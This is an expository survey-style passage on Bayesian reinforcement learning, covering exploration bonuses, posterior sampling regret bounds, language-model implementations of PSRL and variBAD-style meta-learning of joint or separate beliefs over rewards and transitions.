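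The results are clearer in Hunt the Wumpus, a 4 × 4 grid world. The agent has one arrow to kill a monster in an unknown cell, and it dies if it walks into the monster or a pit. A smell indicates that the monster is in a neighbouring cell, and a breeze indicates a pit. The agent earned an average reward of 0.508 per episode with the variance bonus, 0.293 with the better of the two count bonuses, 0.266 with no bonus and 0.183 with BOSS. A count bonus rewards the agent for trying anything new. The variance bonus favours moves that help locate the danger, because it accounts for how a breeze in one cell changes the probability of pits in others.

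The agent knew the reward function in the grid world, so that experiment tested only the transition term, and the Chain results do not show what the reward term contributed. The reward term shrinks only when the agent observes rewards. If they are hidden, σ_R in the worked example stays at 0.29 however often the agent tries the action. A permanent bonus does no harm if it is the same everywhere, but if some rewards are more uncertain than others, the agent will keep returning to the more uncertain ones without learning anything. A Bayes-optimal agent would not do this, because its equation assigns no value to information it cannot obtain.

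### EUBRL: replacing the reward estimate while it is unreliable

Adding a bonus has a further drawback, which is that the estimate underneath may be badly wrong when the agent has little data. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, reduce the weight on the estimate instead. Their agent keeps Dirichlet counts for transitions and a Normal-Gamma distribution for rewards, which covers both the mean and the precision of a Gaussian. It measures the uncertainty in each belief and combines the two into one number E, the sum of their square roots times a scaling factor. The agent then plans with this reward:

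(1 − E/E_max) × r̄ + (E/E_max) × E

E_max is the largest value E can take, usually fixed by the prior. Suppose E_max is 2 and the estimated reward r̄ is 0.6. At the start, E is 2 and the estimate has no influence. When E falls to 1, the two parts have equal weight and the result is 0.8. When E is 0.2, the result is 0.56, and as E approaches zero, the result approaches r̄.

Ma and Lee prove that for a broad class of priors, both the total loss from learning and the number of clearly suboptimal steps come close to the best that any algorithm can guarantee. They also show that the method can fail in a nearly deterministic world, where the Normal-Gamma measure of uncertainty can drop to zero too early because it depends on how much the readings vary. A wrong prior held with high confidence can also leave the agent choosing the worse of two options indefinitely.

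EUBRL averaged 3,473 on the Chain and the variance bonus averaged 3,465, a difference within the margin of error. EUBRL's advantage is clearer on larger problems with rare rewards, such as DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach the reward. EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved a version of DeepSea with random transitions and distracting rewards in every run.

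In EUBRL, the agent keeps separate beliefs about rewards and transitions but combines their uncertainties into one number, E, so it cannot tell from E which belief is uncertain. If reward readings stop, the reward part of E stops changing, and the agent never gives full weight to its estimate, however well it knows the transitions.

### A known task in an unknown world

If the designer can state the task exactly, the reward need not come from readings. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time. A formula might require the agent to visit one location, then another, and never enter a third. The agent knows the formula from the start and has to learn only how its actions move it around.

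A program first converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state records how much of the task the agent has completed. The agent plans over its position, its belief about transitions and the state of the automaton. It receives a reward when the automaton reaches a state that the task requires, and a smaller one for intermediate progress. The formula and the places the agent visits determine these rewards, so the agent learns nothing new about the task from them. On a grid, the transition belief is again a table of Dirichlet counts.

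For planning, Hau and Abate adapt BAMCP so that each simulated step also advances the automaton. A simulation stops early if the automaton enters a state from which the task can no longer succeed. They tested the method on a slippery 10 × 10 grid, where one task was to visit three locations in order. The agent succeeded 99.8% of the time after 75 training episodes, while a method that learned no model needed 125 episodes to reach 99.5%. Ordinary BAMCP, which does not track the automaton, succeeded 7.8% of the time after 75 episodes. Without the smaller rewards for progress, the new method had a 5.7% success rate after 75 episodes and needed 175 to converge.

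The agent can also use its transition model to check the next action before taking it. Hau and Abate added a rule that replaced the chosen action with the second-best one if the chosen action was too likely to break the specification. With this rule, violations during training fell by about 13%.

Counts do not work when the state is continuous, as in balancing a pole on a cart. Hau and Abate instead train several neural networks, each a candidate model of the environment, and keep a probability for each. After each step, they multiply each network's probability by the likelihood it assigned to the observed next state and, if the networks also model rewards, to the observed reward. In that case, one set of probabilities covers both transitions and rewards, so a slip can change the agent's belief about rewards, as it did on the icy field.

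## Posterior sampling: one drawn reward function and one drawn transition model per episode

With posterior sampling (PSRL), the agent solves one ordinary MDP per episode instead of planning over all the beliefs it might come to hold. It took 26 years to prove that PSRL learns at the best possible rate when beliefs about rewards and transitions can be correlated.

### The algorithm

The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson, and in bandit problems researchers still call it Thompson sampling. Strens extended it to MDPs in 2000. Each episode k has four steps:

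1. Draw reward parameters θₖ and transition parameters ηₖ from the current posterior.
2. Compute the optimal policy for the MDP with those parameters.
3. Follow that policy to the end of the episode, recording every state, action and reward reading.
4. Update the posterior with the new data.

If the posterior has product form, the agent makes two independent draws in step 1, one from the belief about rewards and one from the belief about transitions. If the two beliefs are correlated, the agent has to draw θₖ and ηₖ as a pair, because separate draws could produce a combination that it knows to be impossible, such as ice with the goal on the right in the icy field.

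Exploration comes from the randomness of the draws. Early on, the posterior is wide, so successive draws can lead to very different policies. As data accumulate, the draws become more alike and the agent's policy changes less between episodes. In each episode, the agent chooses each policy with the probability that the policy is optimal under its current belief.

Dearden and colleagues had resampled as often as possible. Strens argued for keeping one draw for a whole episode, because the agent then explores in a consistent direction. Suppose a reward lies ten steps to the right, and each draw is equally likely to favour left or right. An agent that redraws at every step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking ten steps right in a row, while one that keeps its draw has a 1 in 2 chance.

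On the Chain, where always moving forward earns about 3,677 per 1,000 steps, Strens's agent earned 3,158 in its first 1,000 steps and 3,611 in the next 1,000. A simpler rule, which usually took the action that looked best and sometimes the one tried least, earned 2,855 and 3,450 over the same periods. In the 264-state maze, the simpler rule earned 1,508 over the first 20,000 steps, against 750 for Strens's agent. By the eighth block of 20,000 steps, the two were almost level, at 1,856 and 1,864.

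Strens did not bound how much reward the agent loses while learning. Osband and colleagues provided a bound in 2013. They also gave the method its present name, because it is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. They compared it with UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm, meaning one that keeps a set of MDPs that fit the data and follows the policy with the highest return in any of them.

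One of their test environments was RiverSwim, which has six states in a row. Swimming left, with the current, always works and earns a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right end is much larger. The others were random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, drawn from the agent's own prior. PSRL used Dirichlet priors for transitions and normal-gamma priors for rewards. The table gives total regret over 10,000 steps, from 20 simulations of each environment:

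| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |

If the environment never resets, the agent can start a new episode whenever its visits to some state-action pair have doubled. The random MDPs favour PSRL because they were drawn from its prior. But PSRL's relative advantage was even larger on RiverSwim, which was not drawn from that prior.

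### Splitting regret into reward errors and transition errors

Write M* for the true MDP and Mₖ for the one the agent draws in episode k. Let π* and πₖ be their optimal policies, and let V(M, π) be the expected return of policy π in M. The regret in episode k is V(M*, π*) − V(M*, πₖ). This is hard to bound directly because it depends on π*, which the agent does not know and may never have followed. Adding and subtracting V(Mₖ, πₖ) gives:

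regret = [ V(M*, π*) − V(Mₖ, πₖ) ] + [ V(Mₖ, πₖ) − V(M*, πₖ) ]

The first bracket is the difference between the best return in the true MDP and the best return in the drawn one. This difference can be nonzero in any single episode, but its expected value is zero because the agent draws Mₖ from the posterior, which is the distribution of M* given the history. For example, if the posterior gives probability 0.7 to an MDP whose best return is 10 and 0.3 to one whose best return is 4, the expected best return is 8.2 for both the true MDP and the drawn one.

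The remaining gap is between the return of πₖ in the drawn MDP and its return in the real one. The agent follows πₖ, so if the drawn MDP overstates the policy's return, the agent collects data where the error lies.

This gap breaks down further, into one contribution per step. At the first step, the two MDPs can differ in the immediate reward and in the probabilities of the next state. Beyond that, what is left is the same gap measured from the next state, so the argument repeats until the episode ends:

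expected regret = E ∑ₕ [ r(sₕ, aₕ, θₖ) − r(sₕ, aₕ, θ*) ] + E ∑ₕ ∑ₛ′ [ P(s′ | sₕ, aₕ, ηₖ) − P(s′ | sₕ, aₕ, η*) ] × Vₖ(s′)

Here h counts the steps of the episode, r is the average reward, θ* and η* are the true parameters, and Vₖ(s′) is the remaining return from s′ in the drawn MDP. The first sum contains the reward errors, and the second contains the transition errors weighted by value.

Suppose an action's true mean reward is 0.5, but its mean reward in the drawn MDP is 0.7. The reward error is 0.2. The action leads to state L or state R, and the probability of L is 0.6 in the drawn MDP but 0.5 in the true one. If L has value 10 in the drawn MDP and R has value 0, the transition error is (0.6 − 0.5) × 10 = 1.

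The reward error is easier to handle because it involves only one number for each state-action pair. After n observations, the error in an average is roughly proportional to 1/√n, regardless of the number of states. The transition error involves a probability for every possible next state, weighted by that state's value under Vₖ, which can be as large as all the reward left in the episode. These weights also depend on the draw, since Vₖ is computed from both θₖ and ηₖ. Standard results about averages require weights fixed in advance, so they do not apply directly.

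From here on, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and K the number of episodes. All bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. In Goo and Hong's analysis, the reward errors add up to at most H√(SAK) and the transition errors to about √(SAH³K), which is larger by a factor of √H, or ten with 100 steps per episode. Learning the rewards as well as the transitions therefore does not change the leading term of the bound.

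### What each analysis assumed about the prior

Osband and colleagues' 2013 regret bound is S√(AH³K), and it holds for any prior. It grows with the square root of K, so running four times as many episodes doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per episode. The proof uses a set of MDPs that lie within a margin of the observed data. The true MDP M* and the drawn MDP Mₖ have the same posterior distribution, so they are equally likely to fall inside this set. The margin is loose because it has to cover errors in all S next-state probabilities at once. This weakens the bound but doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because the algorithm never computes the set.

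Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, improved the bound to √(SAH³K). With 100 states, the new bound is a tenth of the earlier one, and the number of steps needed to reach a given average loss falls by a factor of 100. They handled the reward errors with a standard argument and proved a new lemma for the transitions. If an agent draws next-state probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and uses them to average a fixed list of values, the result is no more spread out, in a precise sense, than a matching Gaussian whose width depends on the number of visits and not on S. The lemma needs a Dirichlet posterior for every state-action pair, so they assumed independent Dirichlet priors for transitions and an independent prior for rewards.

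Their paper also shows that uncertainty about rewards alone can make an optimistic algorithm overestimate value. In one example, the agent moves at random from a starting state to one of many others, half of which give a reward of 1 and half 0, so the true value of the start is 0.5. As the number of states grew, UCRL2's estimate became far too high, even when it was given the exact transitions, while PSRL's stayed stable. UCRL2 uses the highest plausible reward for every state at once. In a single posterior draw, the rewards are too high in some states and too low in others, so the errors largely cancel.

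Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true rate was even better, H√(SAK). They tested this on chains of N states with N steps per episode, where the agent earns a reward only if it moves right at every step. If the conjecture is correct, PSRL's learning time should grow as N³, while UCRL2's own bound predicts growth of N⁵. With N up to 100 and ten random seeds, the measured growth matched both predictions almost exactly. The chains were deliberately hard and were not drawn from the prior, so the results support the conjecture but do not directly test a bound on Bayesian regret.

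These two bounds apply when the reward function and transition model are the same at every step of an episode. In *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023) allowed both to change from one step to the next, which multiplies the number of unknowns by H. Their bound is λH√(SAK) plus a constant T₀. The quantity λ adds the spread of the rewards to a measure of how much the best achievable return varies between states. It is at most H + 1, and much smaller if the agent can get quickly from any state to any other. T₀ covers an initial period before the bound takes hold, and Moradipari and colleagues warn that it can dominate in practice.

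They did not require Dirichlet priors, but they did assume that rewards, transitions and the different steps of the episode were all independent. They needed two further conditions:

- With unlimited data, the agent can identify the true MDP.
- Almost every optimal policy has some chance of visiting almost every state-action pair.

Moradipari and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, all earlier work had also assumed independent reward and transition priors. The 2013 theorem is an exception because it covers any distribution over MDPs.

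In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved a bound of √(SAH³K) for any joint prior, again with rules that can change from step to step. This is the minimax rate, the best any algorithm can guarantee across all such problems.

| Analysis | Prior over rewards and transitions | Rules can change within an episode | Bound on Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Any | No | S√(AH³K) |
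| Osband and Van Roy | Independent, with Dirichlet transitions | No | √(SAH³K) |
| Moradipari and colleagues | Independent, with two further conditions | Yes | λH√(SAK) + T₀ |
| Goo and Hong | Any | Yes | √(SAH³K) |

### How the proof works without independence

The obstacle was the link between the drawn transitions and the values that weight them. Goo and Hong deal with it by comparing both the drawn MDP and the true one with the same observed frequencies, which they call a common empirical reference. In the example above, the drawn probability of L is 0.6 and the true one is 0.5. Suppose L has followed the action on 55% of past visits, and that L is worth 10 in the drawn MDP but 8 in the true one, with R worth nothing in either. The transition error of 1 then splits into three parts:

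- drawn transitions against the data, weighted by the drawn MDP's values: (0.60 − 0.55) × 10 = 0.5
- the data against the true transitions, weighted by the true MDP's values: (0.55 − 0.50) × 8 = 0.4
- the mismatch between the two sets of values: (0.55 − 0.50) × (10 − 8) = 0.1

An MDP's own values are a fixed list of numbers, so when its transitions are paired with them, the error behaves much like the error in an average reward, with no extra factor for the number of states. A bound that holds for the true MDP with high probability also holds for the drawn one, because the two have the same posterior distribution.

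The mismatch introduces an extra factor of √S, because the difference between the two sets of values depends on the data. But the mismatch is a product of two errors, and both shrink as the agent learns. Goo and Hong show that when the model errors and the regret are small, the mismatch is small too. The extra factor therefore appears only in a separate term, S²AH², which hardly grows with the number of episodes.

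That term is still large. For 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, it is 200,000 before constants and logarithms, and the main term does not exceed it until about 100,000 episodes. For about the first 10,000 episodes, the bound is larger than the most reward the agent could lose. The theorem describes learning in the long run, but in practice PSRL can do well much sooner. It did well in the 2013 simulations with 20-step episodes, which lasted only 500 episodes.

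The minimax rate therefore does not require separate priors for rewards and transitions. A designer who knows that the two are related can build this into the prior and keep the guarantee. However, the theorem assumes exact draws, which are easy to compute from two tables of counts but can be computationally difficult from a complicated joint posterior.

The guarantee also applies only to regret averaged over the prior. An MDP with a prior probability of 0.01 could have up to 100 times the average regret. The theorem does not bound regret in an MDP that the prior rules out, such as one whose combination of rewards and transitions the designer wrongly excluded.

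### When the reward and the next state arrive together

Goo and Hong's model draws the reward and the next state jointly, so the two can be correlated within a single visit. For example, a robot pushing a crate might reach state A and receive a reward of 1 if the crate moves, or reach state B and receive 0 if it sticks. The beliefs about rewards and transitions still update separately if θ contains one reward for reaching A and another for reaching B.

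The expected reward of pushing then depends on both beliefs. Suppose the robot already knows the two rewards, started from Dirichlet(1,1) and has reached A on three of four pushes. Its expected reward for the next push is 4/6, or 0.67. If it reaches A again but does not see the reading, the expected reward rises to 5/7, or 0.71, while its belief about θ stays the same.

If the robot keeps only one reward distribution per action and updates it from readings alone, its posterior is no longer exact, because the update ignores the connection between the reading and the next state. Exact updating requires their joint likelihood, even though planning requires only the average reward and the next-state probabilities. The proof still holds because it bounds the reward errors using readings alone and the transition errors using next states alone.

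### The guarantees assume observed rewards

All four bounds assume that the agent receives a reward reading at every step. Without these readings, the split into reward errors and transition errors would still hold, but the reward errors might not shrink, and regret could grow linearly with the number of episodes. Moradipari and colleagues' first condition would also fail, because two MDPs that differ only in their rewards would produce identical histories.

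Other analyses assume that the agent knows the rewards from the start. Goo and Hong make this assumption in a second theorem, for MDPs whose transitions depend on a limited number of parameters. In *OPSRL-SSP*, Xu, Wei and Chen (2026) study tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest cost, with no fixed limit on the number of steps. The agent knows the cost of every action and learns only the transitions. It draws several candidate transition models for each state-action pair and plans with the most favourable one. This achieves the minimax rate for such tasks, while the existing bound for plain posterior sampling is larger by a factor of √S.

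### Posterior sampling with language models

Tables of counts don't work when states and actions are passages of text. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) keep the PSRL algorithm but use three language models to carry out its steps. The first writes a hypothesis about the environment that is plausible under the current posterior, the second chooses actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true, and the third updates the posterior after each episode.

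The posterior is a written summary of what the agent knows about rewards and transitions and how uncertain it is about each. For small MDPs, the designer describes the transition prior in words as a Dirichlet distribution, which prompts the language model to keep visit counts. The summary also records the rewards seen for each state-action pair. A hypothesis drawn from the summary lists a reward and next-state probabilities for every pair. The two beliefs are separate entries in one text, but no rule of probability prevents the language model from changing one when it should update only the other.

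In Wordle, the agent has to guess a hidden five-letter word, and the posterior describes only that word. The word determines both the feedback on each letter and which guess earns the reward, so it replaces θ and η as the single unknown. A wrong guess earns nothing, but the agent still learns a lot from the feedback about which guess would earn the reward. In a similar task, the agent has to find a lock's three-digit code, with feedback on each digit.

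Arumugam and Griffiths compared their PSRL agent with three other designs for language-model agents, and PSRL had the lowest regret on both puzzles. In Wordle, the best of the other designs did not significantly outperform PSRL with GPT-4o even when it used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-4o. None of the prompts told PSRL's models to explore.

They also tested a bandit problem, where only the rewards are unknown. One of five options paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Over 100 choices, the language-model version had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only after they raised the randomness setting of the model that writes hypotheses. At lower settings, the language-model version tended to favour whichever option had paid out most so far. They ran only 20 trials and do not claim that their version is better in general.

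Random transitions were harder. On a version of RiverSwim with three states, the agent's regret kept growing almost in proportion to the number of episodes with GPT-4o, but it matched ordinary PSRL with o1-mini. Adding a fourth state was enough to make the o1-mini version fail too. Arumugam and Griffiths found errors in both parts of the algorithm:

- **Belief:** with GPT-4o, an update occasionally dropped a transition from the summary altogether. With o1-mini on the four-state river, hypotheses still included transitions that do not exist, with invented rewards attached.
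- **Planning:** the model that chooses actions often failed to plan far enough ahead, even when the hypothesis was accurate.

Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well cope with longer rivers.

One limitation of posterior sampling itself would remain even with a perfect language model. The agent only follows policies that are optimal in some MDP it considers possible, so it never gives up reward purely to gain information. Arumugam and Griffiths give the example of a bandit problem where one of ten options pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. An eleventh option always pays a smaller amount that reveals which of the ten is the right one. PSRL never chooses the eleventh option because it is not the best choice under any hypothesis, so the agent has to try the others one at a time. An agent that weighs expected regret against information gained chose the eleventh option first and the correct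 one from then on.

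## variBAD: one learned belief covering both rewards and transitions

Tabular planning and posterior sampling both start from a prior that a designer writes, often as a table of starting counts. A useful prior is much harder to write for a robot whose state is a long list of joint angles and velocities. VariBAD, short for variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning, learns a prior from training tasks and learns how to update it. It represents the agent's belief about both rewards and transitions as a distribution over one short vector.

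### Training tasks in place of a written prior

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2020) lists three obstacles to Bayes-optimal behaviour in large problems. The designer usually doesn't know what form the reward and transition functions take, so there is no obvious θ or η to put a prior on. Even if the form is known, computing the posterior is often intractable. Even with the correct posterior, planning over future beliefs is feasible only for very small tasks.

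Meta-reinforcement learning avoids these obstacles by training an agent on many tasks from one distribution, so that it adapts quickly to new tasks from that distribution. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has a different layout, and training from scratch in each one would be slow and possibly dangerous. A robot that has trained in many kitchens can learn a new one much faster, but it needs far more training data in total and may do badly in a kitchen unlike those it trained in.

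The distribution of training tasks acts as the prior. If the goal is on the left in 80% of training tasks, a well-trained agent starts each new task believing there is about an 80% chance that the goal is on the left. The designer no longer writes this number down but still determines it by choosing the tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that if the new tasks come from a different distribution, the agent's belief updates will be wrong and its policy will not be able to act properly on the resulting beliefs.

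The agent still needs to observe rewards in each new task. Beck and colleagues explain that observations in meta-reinforcement learning must include the reward because the reward function is part of what the agent must infer, whereas in many other problems with a hidden state they do not include it.

### The parts of variBAD

VariBAD represents each task by a vector m, which has only five numbers in the 2019 experiments. The designer does not decide what the numbers mean. Four neural networks use m or a belief about it:

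- The encoder is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a summary of the history from one step to the next. After each step it takes in the latest action, reward reading and state, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over m. This distribution is the agent's belief.
- The reward decoder predicts the reward from m, the state, the action and the next state.
- The transition decoder predicts the next state from m, the state and the action.
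- The policy chooses an action from the current state and the belief's mean and variance.

All tasks share the same decoders, which learn what the tasks have in common, so m only has to capture how the tasks differ. Each value of m gives one reward function and one transition function, so it fixes both θ and η.

In a new task, only the encoder and the policy run, and their weights stay fixed, so the agent adapts only by updating its belief. Training maximizes the total return the policy earns while the agent is still learning about the task, so the policy can learn to explore when the information is worth the reward given up. This approximates a Bayes-optimal policy without planning at test time, but with no formal guarantee.

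### The training objective

Computing the exact posterior over m is not practical, so variBAD uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it. Let q(m | hₜ) be the encoder's output after the history hₜ. Training maximises this quantity, known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO), at each step t:

ELBOₜ = E[ log p(trajectory | m) ] − KL( q(m | hₜ) ‖ q(m | hₜ₋₁) )

The first term is an average over values of m drawn from q(m | hₜ), and it is high when the decoders predict the trajectory well. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step and discourages changes that do not improve the predictions. The belief starts as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number in m.

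The trajectory includes the steps after t, which are available during training because the agent has already finished the task. The encoder takes only past steps as input, but the objective also scores predictions of future steps. The encoder therefore has to learn what past readings imply about places the agent has not yet visited.

The complete objective is the expected return plus a weighted sum of the ELBO terms. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy separately from the encoder and decoders, and the return does not affect the encoder's weights. This is faster and prevents the two goals from interfering with each other.

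The log-probability of the trajectory splits into a transition part and a reward part:

log p(trajectory | m) = log p(s₀ | m) + ∑ᵢ [ log P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, m) + log R(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, m) ]

The transition decoder supplies the terms in P and the reward decoder supplies the terms in R. The agent's actions have no term because the model takes them as given.

### Why the split does not produce two beliefs

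This looks like the split that kept the beliefs apart in the tabular case, but there θ appeared only in the reward terms and η only in the transition terms. Here the same m appears in both:

p(m | h) ∝ p(m) × ∏ᵢ R(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, m) × ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, m)

Suppose two candidates for m are equally likely. The first gives the observed next state a probability of 0.9 and the observed reward a probability of 0.5, for a product of 0.45. The second gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, for a product of 0.54. The second candidate is now more likely, so the observed reward has shifted the agent's belief about transitions towards the second candidate's transition function, even though that function predicted the next state less well.

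Whether this is a mistake depends on the training tasks. Suppose they follow the correlated prior of the icy field, where the type of ground determines which side the goal is on. A single number in m can then represent both facts, with negative values for icy fields and positive values for dry ones. When the agent slips, its belief moves towards negative values, for which the reward decoder predicts a goal on the left. This inference is correct, and the agent has learned it without anyone specifying the correlation.

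If the training tasks contained all four combinations of ground and goal equally often, a slip should not change the predicted goal. An accurate encoder would learn this, but variBAD does not guarantee that it will. In the journal version, Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021) specify that the Gaussian has a diagonal covariance matrix, so the belief treats the numbers in m as independent of one another. This still does not separate rewards from transitions, because each number can affect both decoders.

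Like variBAD, *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) uses one latent variable, a quantity the model infers but never observes, in both its reward and transition models.

### Which decoders the experiments used

The appendix to the 2019 paper shows that the experiments did not use the whole design. For the gridworld, it lists only a reward decoder, with one output for each of the 25 cells. For the simulated robots, Zintgraf and colleagues state that they trained with only a reward decoder, even on the Walker task, where the dynamics vary.

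Leaving out the transition decoder removes the terms in P from the objective. The encoder still receives states and actions, so a state change can affect the belief, but training now favours only information that helps to predict rewards. This loses nothing in the gridworld, because every move has the same effect in every task.

The Walker result is more surprising. The encoder is not trained to maximise return, so without a transition decoder, m only has to represent the robot's dynamics as far as they help predict rewards. Zintgraf and colleagues still found that this version performed better. This may be because predicting a robot's full next state is much harder than predicting a single reward, so errors in the state predictions could dominate training.

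If the reward decoder were left out instead, the encoder could still receive rewards as input, but training would not teach it to store their information about the goal unless that information also helped to predict state changes.

Without its two decoders and the ELBO, variBAD becomes RL², an earlier method that trains a recurrent network only to maximize return. An RL² agent can also learn to adapt to new tasks, but it has no explicit belief for a researcher to inspect.

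### Searching a 5 by 5 grid

In the gridworld, the agent is uncertain only about rewards. It starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and has to find a goal, which can be in any cell except those around the start. The reward is 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. After every 15 steps the agent returns to the start, but the goal does not move. Zintgraf and colleagues trained the agent to maximise its return over four of these episodes, or 60 steps (one passage in the 2019 paper misprints this as 45).

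A reward of −0.1 rules out the current cell and leaves the other candidates equally likely. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore searches unvisited cells until it finds the goal, then returns directly to it in later episodes. Posterior sampling goes directly to one randomly drawn goal at a time, so it often crosses cells it has already ruled out.

The Bayes-optimal policy matched the return of a policy that knew the goal from the second episode on. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, matched it from the third episode, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. Four of the 20 runs learned the exact Bayes-optimal solution. The other 16 came close, but after the first episode their unsearched cells did not all lie on a shortest path from the start.

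RL² also came close to the Bayes-optimal return, though none of its runs found the exact solution. Its performance dropped after the fourth episode, where its training had ended, and variBAD's did not.

The reward decoder shows what the agent believes. Its predicted probability of a reward fell to zero in cells the agent had visited, and once the agent found the goal, the variance of m dropped almost to zero. The predicted probabilities were generally a little higher than the exact posterior.

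### Simulated robots

Zintgraf and colleagues also tested variBAD in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two of the tasks, a four-legged "ant" or a two-legged "half-cheetah" has to run either forwards or backwards. In a third, the half-cheetah has to run at an unknown target speed. In the Walker task, the physical parameters of the system vary.

Only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode of 200 steps. VariBAD came close to a policy that was given the task, and it did better than RL² at inferring which way the half-cheetah should run. PEARL, which was also compared, infers a latent task variable but acts on a random draw from its belief, much like posterior sampling. It began to perform well only in the third episode, because until then it could spend a whole episode running the wrong way, but it needed much less training data than variBAD.

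These tasks require little exploration, because the robot receives an informative reward at every step and can identify the task after a few movements. Rewards are rarer in a navigation task that Zintgraf and colleagues added in 2021, where the agent has to find a goal on a semicircle and is rewarded only near it. VariBAD learned to walk along the semicircle until it found the goal, while PEARL went to one guessed location per episode. VariBAD was also the first method to fully solve two of the three tasks in Meta-World ML1, a robot-arm benchmark.

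RL² sometimes performed worse when the half-cheetah was reset to the start after reaching its target speed. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the network may have stopped storing the target speed because it could infer it from the robot's current velocity. After a reset, the velocity is low and no longer indicates the target. They expect this to be less of a problem for variBAD, whose training makes m represent the task itself.

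### One latent variable or two

The alternative is to give rewards and transitions separate latent variables. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) compares the two designs directly. In an ordinary hidden-parameter MDP, unobserved quantities such as friction or motor strength change the dynamics from task to task. Perez and colleagues also let hidden parameters change the reward function.

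Their joint model has one latent variable that affects both rewards and dynamics, as in variBAD. Their structured model has one for rewards and another for dynamics, with independent priors. Each predictor receives only its own variable, so the two beliefs update separately, as in the tabular case. The designer has to know in advance which aspects of the task vary.

The structured model should need fewer training tasks than a joint model. Three independent factors with ten values each give 1,000 possible tasks. Perez and colleagues argue that a joint model would need to train on a substantial share of these, whereas a structured model could learn the factors separately from about 30 cases in total.

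Perez and colleagues first demonstrated the structured model on a cart that has to swing up a pole and bring its tip to a target position. The agent was given the correct equations and had to infer only the strength of its controls, the length of the pole and the target. After 200 random steps, its estimates were accurate. When the target later moved, only the belief about the target changed. Because the agent already had the equations, the result shows that the inference works but not that a network can learn the separation by itself.

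In the harder test, the simulated ant had to run in one of eight directions while one of its four legs did not respond to commands. Perez and colleagues held out one direction, which left 28 combinations of leg and direction, and trained on 12 of them. The joint model had eight latent dimensions, and the structured model had four for each factor. The agents planned with the learned models and refitted their beliefs every ten steps.

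The joint and structured models performed equally well on five new combinations of familiar legs and directions. Both did better than PEARL, which had used up to 15 times as much training data. The structured model did best on the held-out direction. By the counting argument, it should also have beaten the joint model on the new combinations, but two factors may have given too few combinations to show a difference. Perez and colleagues expect a larger benefit with more factors.

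### Separate beliefs with exact updates

*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) keeps the beliefs separate and also avoids variational inference. The paper argues that variational approximations often prevent an agent from telling tasks apart. In its method, GLiBRL, neural networks learn a set of features during training, and the predicted reward in each task is the sum of these features weighted by θ. A second set of features, weighted by η, predicts the next state.

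The prior has product form, and the posterior can be computed exactly. Suppose there is one reward feature, and the prior for its weight has mean 0 and precision 1, in units of the noise precision. If the agent receives a reward of 3 when the feature equals 2, the precision rises to 1 + 2² = 5 and the mean to (2 × 3)/5 = 1.2. Observing a state change but not the reward would leave both unchanged.

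However, an agent with separate beliefs cannot use a correlation between rewards and transitions that variBAD could learn, such as the one in the icy field.

On two sets of robot-arm tasks where both rewards and transitions vary, GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate of the methods tested, including variBAD. On the smaller set, the older method MAML had a slightly better average rank across individual tasks. GLiBRL also matched or beat variBAD on the MuJoCo running tasks with a tenth of the training steps, but it used a more data-efficient algorithm to train the policy there. It also left out transition inference on those tasks because only the rewards varied. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of separating the beliefs, because GLiBRL also replaces approximate updates with exact ones.

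A Bayes-optimal policy generally depends on how uncertain the agent is. The policy in variBAD receives the variance of the belief, but GLiBRL's policy receives only the posterior means. In You and Kurniawati's experiments, adding the covariances made training very unstable.

### Training the belief on the true task

The designer of a set of training tasks usually knows the description of each one, such as the goal's location. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, use this privileged information to train a belief network. The network predicts the task description from the history, and training penalises it for giving the true description a low probability. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions approach the true posterior. The agent doesn't need the description in a new task.

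The description determines what the belief is about. The network learns a belief about θ if the description contains only a goal location, and about both θ and η if it also includes friction or motor strength. When the description has several parts, Humplik and colleagues predict each part independently, and they expect this to overstate the uncertainty.

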